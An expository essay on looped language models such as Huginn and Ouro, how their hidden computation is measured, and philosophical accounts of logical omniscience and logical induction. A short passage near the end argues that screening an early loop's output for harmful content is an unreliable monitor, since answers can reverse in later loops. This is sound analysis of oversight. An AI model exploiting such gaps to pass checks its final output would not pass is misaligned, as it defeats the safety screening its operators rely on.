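When a model writes a chain of thought, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. Ouro, a family of small language models from 2025, has 49,152 possible tokens, so each token carries less than 16 bits, while the last layer holds 2,048 numbers at each position. Some models avoid this bottleneck by sending the numbers themselves back through the network, which lets them reason for longer without writing anything.

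### Two ways to send activations back

Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the last layer's activations back into the model as its next input instead of sampling a token. The model can repeat this several times before it returns to writing words. Zhu, Wang and colleagues call such an input a "continuous thought" in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025).

Like a written token, each continuous thought takes up a position and a full forward pass, so it adds the same serial depth. Yang, Han and colleagues therefore count Coconut among the methods that add computation by lengthening the sequence (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026). Filler tokens also lengthen the sequence, but they carry no results back to the first layer.

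The other design repeats layers at a single position. Geiping and colleagues trained a model of this kind, Huginn, on 800 billion tokens in 2025. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, a team that includes several of Huginn's authors, describe its three parts. A prelude of ordinary layers turns the input into activations e. A middle block R then runs r times, starting from random numbers s₀:

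sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

Finally, a coda of ordinary layers turns sᵣ into probabilities for the next token. The block receives e again on every loop, so the question stays available however many loops it runs. In training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that users could later choose how many loops to run.

McLeish and colleagues also converted ordinary models into looped ones. They kept two layers of Llama-3.2-1B for the prelude, four for the looped block and two for the coda. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, of which only eight are distinct. After further training on mathematics, the converted models did better on mathematical problems than the originals did with the same amount of training computation.

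### An answer after every loop

Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers. If M is one run through the stack, the model with t loops is

F⁽ᵗ⁾ = head ∘ M ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ embedding,

with t copies of M. Reading from the right, the embedding turns tokens into numbers, each M processes them again, and the head converts the result into probabilities for the next token. With one loop, this is an ordinary transformer. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, found it unstable and settled on four, which makes a full run 96 layers deep. On most tests it does about as well as ordinary models with 4 billion parameters.

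The head can read the result of any loop, so the model has a complete prediction after one loop, another after two, and so on. A learned exit gate decides which one to use. After loop t, the gate outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has got that far. The probability of stopping at loop t is then

p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. In use, nothing is random. The model adds up p(1), p(2) and so on, and stops when the total reaches a threshold q, which whoever runs the model can set. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first three loops, the totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four.

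Zhu and colleagues reward the gate for spreading its probabilities across loops. Otherwise it would tend toward always choosing the last loop, because later loops usually predict better, so they would get more weight in training and improve further. With this reward, the training objective is a weighted form of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), with the exit loop as the latent variable. They then freeze the rest of the network and train the gate to continue only where another loop lowers the loss on a token by more than about 0.005 nats.

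With the gate, the model scored about 66% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, using an average of 2.5 loops. It scored 67% with four loops on every question. A much simpler rule, stopping once the activations barely change, came within one or two points of the gate.

### The same facts, better used

Zhu and colleagues tested separately whether looping lets a model store more facts and whether it helps a model combine them. For storage, they trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, showing them each biography 1,000 times. They used the probabilities each model gave to the correct details to calculate how many bits it had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they used one loop or four. Not counting the name, one person's details, such as birth date, university and employer, amount to about 47.6 bits, so a model with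 10 million parameters can store the details of about 420,000 people.

The test of combination used trees of arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The expression "+ × 5 7 4" stands for (5 × 7) + 4 = 39, so the answer is 16. The models had to answer without writing any steps, and a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Layers | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
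|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2, looped six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3, looped four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6, looped twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Every looped model here does as much computation as the one with 12 separate layers. Those 12 layers could do anything that two layers looped six times can do, since training could in principle make all six pairs identical. The gap between 34.8% and 78% therefore comes from which solution training finds, not from a lack of depth. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing layers gives training fewer programs to search, which makes a repeated procedure easier to learn.

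Looped models also needed fewer training questions to learn Yao and colleagues' three-hop chains, which fits the earlier evidence that sharing layers can repair two-hop failures. Zhu and colleagues are less sure how looped models compare with a 24-layer model that uses the same amount of computation, because one of the 24-layer model's results may reflect chance or poor tuning.

The full-size Ouro model also improves a lot on real questions. Its MMLU score was 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows how much the improvement varied by subject.

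| MMLU subject | One loop | Four loops |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 31% | 79% |
| Formal logic | 24% | 58% |
| High-school psychology | 42% | 84% |
| High-school geography | 44% | 82% |
| Abstract algebra | 27% | 36% |
| Global facts | 36% | 39% |
| Moral scenarios | 24% | 26% |

Zhu and colleagues see the large gains in mathematics and logic, and the small gain in global facts, as strong evidence that loops help with reasoning and not with knowledge. Other subjects fit this pattern less well: scores roughly doubled in psychology and geography, which depend heavily on facts, but rose by only 9 points in abstract algebra. Loops may also help the model retrieve stored facts, as written thinking does, so an encoded fact might not enter K(b) until the third or fourth loop. The scores after one loop are a poor guide to how an ordinary 24-layer model would perform, because Ouro learned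 to spread its computation over four loops.

### Joining routes in a few loops

Looping is well suited to problems where short connections combine into longer ones. Suppose that a model has stored some of the flights between n cities in its parameters, and the prompt lists others. The question is whether any route connects two given cities. Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single looped layer can answer every such question after

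1 + ⌈log₂ max(1, D)⌉

loops, where the brackets mean rounding up. To find D, take the shortest route between each pair of connected cities and count the flights on the longest of these routes.

The model keeps a table of the pairs of cities it has found to be connected. Each loop joins any two routes in the table that meet and adds the stored flights. The table covers at least every single flight after the first loop, every route of two flights after the second, and every route of four after the third. Routes of 1,000 flights take 11 loops. In the paper's comparison, Coconut-style continuous thoughts take a number of steps proportional to D.

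The proof uses an idealised network in which every position can read every other, whereas a position in a language model can read only earlier ones. The network also rounds its activations to 0 or 1 at each step and needs 2n numbers per position, or 20,000 for 10,000 cities. The number of loops grows slowly, but the arithmetic in each loop grows in proportion to n³. The proof constructs suitable parameters by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. Zhu and colleagues say that the proof does not by itself explain Ouro's results. Ouro runs at most four loops, so it is a network of fixed depth and the TC⁰ limit still applies to its direct answers.

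### Where the gains stop

More loops help only up to a point. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped models of 140 and 370 million parameters with an average of 2 to 12 loops, then tested them with up to 24. Gains ended near the number of loops used in training. The loss after T loops closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT),

where L∞ is the level that further loops approach but never beat, Z sets the size of the gap above it and z sets how fast the gap closes.

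One of their 140-million-parameter models, trained with an average of eight loops, had a loss of 3.28 nats per token after one loop, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight. Setting L∞ = 2.95, Z = 0.83 and z = 0.93 reproduces these losses and gives the following values for loop counts in between and above eight.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.28 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
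| Gap above L∞ | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | below 0.000001 |

Each loop removes about 60% of the remaining gap, so the second eight loops barely lower the loss. Three constants can fit almost any three falling losses, so this example illustrates the law but doesn't test it. Prairie and colleagues tested a version that combines the law with the effects of training, and it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit to within about 1% on average.

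In that combined version, the gap closes more slowly for models trained with more loops. A model trained with 12 loops needs three times as many loops as one trained with 4 to close the same share of its gap. Four loops may therefore complete one model's computation but only part of another's.

### When extra loops do harm

The curve in *Parcae* flattens but never turns upward, whereas Ouro gets worse if it runs too many loops. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% on MMLU with four loops and 64.5% with eight. The drop is much larger when the model also writes a chain of thought. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 76.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with four loops per token and 39.3% with eight. Small errors on each token probably accumulate over a long chain.

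Each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input, so a small increase in each loop can compound quickly. If each loop multiplies a number by 1.1, 32 loops multiply it by about 21, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 3% of its original size. Prairie and colleagues found that training runs failed when the part of the network that carries activations from one loop to the next had learned a factor of 1 or more. Their design keeps this factor below 1.

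Yang, Han and colleagues studied the same problem with a single transformer block that learned to add four-digit numbers in four loops. In some versions, the activations grew with every extra loop until accuracy collapsed. Other versions rescaled the activations after each update. This kept the activations bounded, but these versions settled into fixed points (states that another loop leaves unchanged) that gave wrong answers.

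To fix this, they vary the number of loops in training and penalise the network when a loop amplifies small changes in its activations. This kept accuracy on addition at 100% for every number of loops tested. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Ouro's accuracy fell from 80.1% after four loops to 60.1% after eight with ordinary further training, and from 82.0% to 74.5% with the new method.

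Models trained with more loops from the start can also do worse. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter programming models on 18 trillion tokens, with different numbers of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model without looping scored 43.0%, the model with two loops 64.4% and the model with three loops 27.6%.

The cause may be peculiar to the design, which saves time by running loops in parallel. It shifts the activations by one position between loops, so that the second loop for one token can run alongside the first loop for the next. Each token therefore begins its second loop with a neighbouring token's activations instead of its own. This mismatch harms performance about equally on every loop, while the benefit of each additional loop shrinks after the second. Models that run their loops in sequence don't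 have this mismatch.

### Answers that change on the way

An average score can hide many changes to individual answers. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) compared Huginn's answers to 128 MMLU questions at earlier loops with its answers after 32 loops.

| Compared with loop 32 | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then differently wrong | Same answer |
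|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 25 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| Loop 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| Loop 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| Loop 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| Loop 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

Between loops 4 and 32, accuracy rose by 13 points, from 27 correct answers to 44. The model also lost 7 correct answers, so K(b) at 32 loops needn't contain everything in K(b) at 4. In the second half of the run, the model changed 20 answers and ended with two fewer correct, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

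Huginn's measured accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. When it had to choose the label of an answer, it was right on 27 of 128 ARC science questions (21%), fewer than guessing would get. When Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option on another set of 32 ARC questions, it was right 49% of the time. Counting how loops change its ARC answers under the first method is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows.

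The scores for each option can keep changing after the model's answer has settled. If option A leads option B by 2 points and a loop adds 3 to both, the lead is unchanged, and B overtakes A only if it gains more than 2 points on A. In a larger set of Huginn runs, ignoring these shared shifts reduced the measured size of score changes between neighbouring loops by 45%. Waiting for the scores to stop changing would therefore often run the model for more loops than necessary. Luo and Yu's criteria use the completed run, so they can help explain why an answer stayed the same but can't be used to decide when to stop.

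Zhu and colleagues report even larger changes in Ouro. They asked it whether pairs of questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its answers after two loops matched those after four on only 36.1% of 1,000 pairs. They interpret this as a sign that the model updates its decision as it computes. But two independent coin tosses would agree half the time, so 36% suggests that the model favored "yes" at one loop and "no" at the other. A change in overall bias would produce this result without any reasoning about particular pairs. Measuring accuracy at each loop would help to distinguish between these explanations.

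### What one loop is worth

Running a block of layers twice costs as much computation as having two different blocks. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of the benefit it brings. They trained models with the same total depth but 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops, in 116 runs, and fitted the loss to

L = E + A·(N₁ + r^φ·N₂)^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

N₁ is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N₂ is the number in the looped block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, each extra loop would help as much as a new block, and if it were 0, extra loops would not help.

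The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46), but takes as much compute as 4. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The exponent fell to 0.38 when training adjusted the network using only the last few loops, a common shortcut, and rose to 0.65 when several parallel streams of activations connected the loops.

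These figures are based on average loss on web text, which depends on stored facts as well as reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal computation in which looped models do worse on tests of factual knowledge but as well or better on tests of reasoning. This agrees with the experiments on biographies and arithmetic trees, where loops added no storage but greatly improved calculation.

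A model can also loop while it writes a chain of thought, but the loops then use computation that could have gone to a longer chain. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given further training with and without loops, on AIME competition problems. The looped versions gained more from each doubling of computation, but at equal computation they were less accurate than the version without loops.

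In the Ouro-style version, the second loop often didn't help. It changed the loss by at most 0.001 on 52% of tokens and raised it by more than that on 22%. You et al. then trained a model to choose the number of loops for each token. With at most two loops, it averaged 40.6% across ten tests, compared with 37.7% without looping, and used 1.21 times as much computation per token. Looping twice on every token scored 39.4% and used almost twice as much computation as not looping.

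### Counting computation that leaves no text

For these models, the number of visible tokens doesn't measure how much thinking took place. Ouro runs through its stack of layers 400 times whether it writes 100 tokens with four loops each or 400 tokens with one loop each, but a reader sees a quarter as much text in the first case. Waiting time is no better a measure, since the parallel design in *LoopCoder-v2* takes only slightly longer with two loops than with one. The number of forward passes is also ambiguous, because four loops can be counted as one pass or as four.

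To measure K(b) in a looped model, an experimenter therefore has to fix the number of loops per token as well as the number of tokens. If the model has an exit gate, the budget is a stopping rule, and the experimenter should report both the gate's threshold and the average number of loops it produced. Each loop's output can then count as the model's answer at that loop's budget. A question may enter K(b) at the second loop, drop out at the fourth and not return.

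This complicates attempts to monitor a model. Zhu and colleagues propose screening the output of an early loop for harmful content before the user sees anything, because they consider it a reliable proxy for the final output. Their results on the Quora pairs give reason to doubt this, since an answer that passes the screen at the second loop could be reversed by the fourth.

The largest looped models in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is looped too. If so, each of its scores without reasoning tokens was obtained with a particular number of loops, and we need to know that number to compare the score fairly with an ordinary transformer's direct answers.

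## Formal accounts that tie knowledge to computation

A language model computes in steps, so experimenters can count its loops, tokens and samples. The standard logic of knowledge leaves those steps out, which is why its agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella write W′ for the set of worlds an agent can't rule out. The agent knows p, written Kp, exactly when p is true in every world in W′. If p entails q, then q is also true in all those worlds, so Kp implies Kq.

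On this account, an agent knows mathematical truths even without a premise. "8,633 is composite" is true in every possible world, so it is true throughout W′ whatever the agent's information. An agent who has never heard of division therefore knows it, and would learn nothing from trial division. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites Robert Stalnaker's point that this account can't explain why anyone would contemplate facts they already know, even though philosophers spend most of their time doing so.

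### Why obvious steps add up

One repair is to let W′ contain impossible worlds, where logic or arithmetic fails. Halpern and Pucella find this natural for someone who doesn't know whether a number is prime. Such a person considers both a world where 8,633 is composite and an impossible one where it is prime. A quick test removes worlds that are plainly wrong, and more computation allows a stricter test. Both worlds remain until the 24th division, which removes the one where 8,633 is prime.

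But if worlds can break any logical law, an agent could know that it is cold and wet without knowing that it is wet. A seemingly reasonable fix is to require agents to believe the trivial consequences of their beliefs, but Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that this requirement brings omniscience back. Any proof is a chain of trivial steps, so an agent that believes the premises must believe each step in turn, up to the conclusion. Elga and Rayo (2021) point out in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that degrees of belief have the same problem, because if confidence can't fall across any obvious step, it can't fall across the whole chain.

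### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's solution is to separate what an agent believes from what it can infer. They choose a set of inference rules and count each use of a rule as one step. The formula ⟨n⟩Bp means that the agent believes p after some sequence of n steps of reasoning. Steps add up, so if an agent can come to believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two, it can believe q after four, using the last step to infer q from the other two beliefs. In their model, a step takes each world the agent considers possible and adds something that follows from what is already true there.

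This gives a surprisingly low number for 8,633. Suppose that multiplying two numbers is one step, and concluding that a product of two smaller numbers is composite is another. Before thinking, the agent doesn't believe that 8,633 is composite, but it can believe it after two steps, by multiplying 89 by 97 and drawing the conclusion. The formula is true even if the agent has no idea which numbers to multiply, because it requires only that some two-step chain exists. It measures the length of a proof but not the search for one, so a 2,048-bit RSA number is also two steps from being known to be composite.

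When n is small, Bjerring and Skipper read ⟨n⟩Bp as the ability to immediately form the belief that p. That is plausible for drawing an everyday conclusion from two beliefs, but not for factoring. They also define a formula for what the agent believes after *any* n steps, but it covers only present beliefs, because an agent can use its steps to repeat what it already believes. A modeller could include the search for factors by allowing only the rule "divide by the next prime", which puts the agent's strategy into the logic. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, outlines a more general framework that counts the resources an agent's inferences use as it follows its chosen strategy.

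### What the agent's own procedure returns

A different approach starts from the search procedure, as Halpern, Moses and Vardi did in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They describe an agent's state as a pair (A, ℓ), where A is an algorithm and ℓ is the agent's data. Given a statement p, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of p, written Xp, if

A(p, ℓ) = "Yes".

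An answer of "No" means the agent doesn't know p, not that p is false. The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because, for any yes-or-no question, one of two trivial programs ("always say Yes" and "always say No") gives the right answer, but an agent that could run both wouldn't know which to trust.

An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when Kp holds and "No" only when it doesn't. If A is trial division with a limit of 23 divisions, a sound version returns "?" when asked whether 8,633 is composite. With a limit of 24, it returns "Yes". An unsound version might return "Yes" to "8,633 is prime" after 23 failures, and Halpern and colleagues would call the result a belief. The failures justify 99% confidence in "prime", which none of the answers "Yes", "No" and "?" can express. Logical induction, a theory in which probabilities for mathematical claims change as computation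 proceeds, is designed for such cases.

The agent's algorithm must finish within one round, the model's unit of time, so a longer calculation has to be split across several rounds. The modeller therefore limits the agent's computation by deciding how much fits into a round.

The drawback is that knowledge now depends on which algorithm the agent uses. With a limit of one step, an agent using trial division doesn't know that 8,633 is composite, while an agent using Fermat's difference-of-squares method does. Without restrictions on the algorithm, there are also no general laws about what an agent knows. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* recovers some laws by limiting agents to systems of deduction rules. If the resulting procedure runs in polynomial time, the agent's knowledge counts as feasible.

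### Fast methods for whole families of questions

Aaronson asks whether the agent knows any fast method, rather than tying knowledge to one procedure. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A program could eventually find the next prime after it, but nobody would call that prime known. According to Aaronson, this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first prime but no method proved to be similarly fast for the second. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the number of digits.

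Aaronson treats each question as one of an infinite family, so that he can consider how the time needed to answer grows as the questions get larger. "Is 89 × 97 equal to 8,633?" belongs to multiplication, which has a fast method. "What are the prime factors of 8,633?" belongs to factoring, for which nobody has published a fast method that runs on an ordinary computer. Someone can therefore know the answer to the first question and not the second, although both concern the same fact.

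Determining whether 8,633 is prime is easier than finding its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, which takes 13 squarings and a few doublings to find, reducing the result each time. This proves that 8,633 is composite without revealing a factor. Some composite numbers pass this test, but since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time method that is always right. On Aaronson's account, someone who has learned such a method already knows how to tell that 8,633 is composite before doing the calculation, but this does not extend to finding its factors.

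Whether an agent counts as knowing an answer can depend on which family of questions the question is grouped with. Aaronson gives the example of 432,150, which is obviously composite to anyone who notices the final zero. Similarly, anyone who notices that 8,633 is a difference of two squares can factor it at once. Aaronson requires the agent to know a fast method for some family and to recognise that the question belongs to it.

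This approach has the advantage of keeping a form of logical closure. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic functions and rules for combining them, such as applying one function to the output of another. The functions one can build this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent can therefore know how to do everything that follows from its methods by these rules without being able to compute everything.

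But this approach, like the theorems about networks of fixed depth, reveals little about any single question. Even perfect play in ordinary chess takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰. Aaronson replies that growth rates usually predict which practical problems are hard, but admits that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of omniscience.

*Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) uses growth rates to test logics instead of agents. A logic avoids omniscience if, whenever it proves "the agent knows F", it also has a proof of F that is at most polynomially longer than that statement. Under common assumptions in complexity theory, the usual logics of knowledge fail this test, because a short claim to know F may have only very long proofs of F. An alternative is to include the evidence in the claim, as in "8,633 is composite because it equals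 89 × 97". An agent that tries dividing by each prime in order can't make that claim until its 24th division, when it reaches 89.

### The same fact under different questions

Whether someone can produce an answer also depends on how the question is put. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes Jack, who can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked where she lives, but can't name her when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say simply that Jack knows this fact, or that he doesn't, we will wrongly predict his response to one of the two questions. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which lists the information available under each condition. Here is one for an agent who multiplies quickly and factors slowly.

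| Question | Available before thinking | Available after 24 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is 89 × 97 equal to 8,633? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 8,633 prime? | Probably not | No |
| What is a prime factor of 8,633? | Nothing relevant | 89 |

The "yes" in the first row need not be stored anywhere, because an access table doesn't distinguish an encoded fact from a fast calculation. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it was in the warehouse or printed to order.

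In their later paper, Elga and Rayo describe thinking as a series of updates to the table. Attending to a new question makes its obvious consequences available, and these carry over to the other rows. Dividing by 89 reveals the product 89 × 97, which the agent can then use to answer all three questions. They treat the choice of what to think about next as a decision like any other. An agent who is 99% sure after 23 divisions may reasonably stop if a wrong answer would do little harm.

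Their model represents each row by ordinary probabilities over possible worlds, so "8,633 is composite" has a probability of 1 in every row. The probability that the *sentence* "8,633 is composite" is true varies from row to row, as if the agent were unsure what the words and symbols mean. Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* that ignorance about words can't explain the hard cases. Schwarz once explained to a ten-year-old why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. She already knew every step, including what the words meant, but hadn't put the steps together.

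Schwarz considers it promising to model a mind's information as divided into fragments, but finds existing models too crude. People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. People may also fail because the information is in the wrong format. The expressions "8,633" and "89 × 97" pick out the same number, but getting from the first to the second takes work.

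### Information that computation can create

Information theory can quantify what computation achieves, but not with Claude Shannon's measure of information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Under Shannon's measure, no calculation on a message can increase the information it contains about its source, a result called the data processing inequality. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information about the original text as the decrypted message does, provided that the encrypted message determines the key.

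*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the unlimited observer with a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Let X be what the observer sees and Y what it has to predict. The information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve after seeing X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise without seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, I_V equals Shannon's measure. Otherwise, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message. The 2020 paper says that this invalidates the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says that it doesn't violate the inequality. These statements are compatible because the inequality still holds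 for Shannon information, which computation doesn't increase, but doesn't hold for I_V.

Trial division is a worked example. Of the 3,600 four-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 1,061 are prime, so the uncertainty about whether a random one is prime is 0.87 bits. Knowing the number determines whether it is prime, so the number carries all 0.87 bits of Shannon information before any division is done. Suppose an observer can't divide but can read the results of someone else's divisions. The middle column shows the average usable information for this observer, and the last column shows the usable information for 8,633 alone.

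| Primes tried | Average over all 3,600 numbers | For 8,633 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Up to 13 | about 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Up to 83 | 0.85 | −6.4 |
| Up to 89 | 0.87 | +0.5 |

For a single case, usable information is the log₂ of the ratio of the probability an observer gives the truth with the results to the probability it gives without them. For example, 8,633 is composite, and the observer initially gives this a probability of 70.5%. After 23 failed divisions, the probability falls to 0.84%, so the usable information is log₂(0.0084/0.705), or about −6.4. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the observer would have done better to ignore the input. A computation that informs an observer about numbers in general can therefore mislead it about a particular number.

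The measure also shows what a probe can establish. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that if V contains every function, two representations that can be converted into each other are equally useful. If a linear probe detects "composite" in a late layer of a language model but not in an early one, the layers in between have made the answer usable by a linear reader, even though the question already determined it.

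### Is every limit arbitrary?

Each of these accounts requires choosing a limit, such as the number of steps, the length of a round or the rules in V. The main objection is that any such choice looks arbitrary, since it is unclear why an agent should know what it can work out in 24 divisions but not what takes 25.

Aaronson replies that some boundaries depend less on our choices than others. The distinction between n steps and 2n depends on details of the machine, and the distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse to separate checking an answer from finding one. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth avoids both problems. This is a good reply for families of questions, but it can't set a limit for a single case such as 8,633.

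The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that there is no sharp limit, just as a series of slightly different colour samples has no exact point where it stops being red. He holds that it is never definitely true that an agent fails to know a trivial consequence of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a simple machine that believes p₁ and a series of conditionals, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can draw one inference. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it definitely doesn't believe before it draws the inference. An engineer can give a machine an exact limit, even if the limit is vague for people.

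The remaining reply is that the limit should depend on the purpose. Bjerring and Skipper leave the rules and the number of steps open so that others can model stronger or weaker reasoners. Elga and Rayo doubt that one standard of obviousness would suit every purpose. They still require the conditions in an access table to be fine enough to predict what the agent does and coarse enough to describe it systematically. Schwarz is less sure that a suitable level of description exists, because failures of access may depend on details of storage that follow no simple pattern.

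For a known procedure, though, the claim can include the limit. An agent that tests 8,633 by dividing it by successive primes knows after 24 divisions, but not after 23, that the number is composite, and this statement isn't arbitrary. The difficulty returns only when someone asks whether the agent knows and doesn't specify the number of divisions.

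## Logical induction and beliefs dated by computing time

The 99% confidence that 8,633 is prime after 23 failed divisions comes from counting similar numbers. Most unsettled mathematical statements have no such convenient set of cases to count, so a theory of belief under limited computation has to explain what makes one probability more sensible than another before there is a proof.

Ordinary probability theory can't describe how beliefs change with computing time, because it assumes logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, anyone who obeys the rules of probability must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish uncertainty that requires observation to resolve, such as how a coin landed, from uncertainty that calculation alone can resolve, such as a digit of π.

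The classic defence of the rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a reasoner with limited time can't always avoid such bets. Someone who gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is, and a bookmaker who has already computed the digit can't lose. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book argument but limit how much the bookmaker can compute.

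### Prices, proofs and traders

The theory of logical induction measures time in days. By day n, a deductive process has proved a finite set of statements, Dₙ, and it never removes statements from the set. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner's belief in a statement φ on day n is a price, Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.10, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 10 cents that day.

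A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day in response to the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows at most polynomially with n. A trader can't always cash in its shares, because some statements may never be proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its holdings in every world that is still possible on day n, meaning every way of making statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds possible at the time, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits them.

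Suppose that shares of φ and not-φ each cost $0.60. A trader sells one of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the trader owes $1 and is certain to gain $0.20 without knowing anything about φ. If each share cost $0.40, the trader would make the same profit by buying both.

One such trade doesn't exploit the market, because its gain is bounded at $0.20. But if the two prices kept adding up to $1.20, the trader could repeat the sale every day and gain without limit at no risk. A logical inductor can therefore make this mistake only finitely many times. The limit on losses excludes traders that profit only by staking ever larger sums, such as one that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000.

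A trader can also exploit a price that doesn't reflect a proof. If a share of "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one a day, risking 50 cents a day until the proof appeared in Dₙ and gaining 50 cents a day from then on.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm that computes one. The algorithm has three parts, called TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker.

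TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one, with the k-th trader on its list starting on day k. Budgeter makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. TradingFirm would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the rest, so it would also exploit the market.

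MarketMaker then looks for prices at which TradingFirm gains almost nothing. Suppose the firm consists of two traders. At price p, one buys 10 × (0.30 − p) shares of a statement and the other buys 30 × (0.70 − p), where a negative number means selling. At $0.60, the first sells three shares and the second buys three, so the firm gains nothing whether the statement is true or false. If the firm were still a net buyer at $1, MarketMaker would set the price at $1, where a share can't make a profit.

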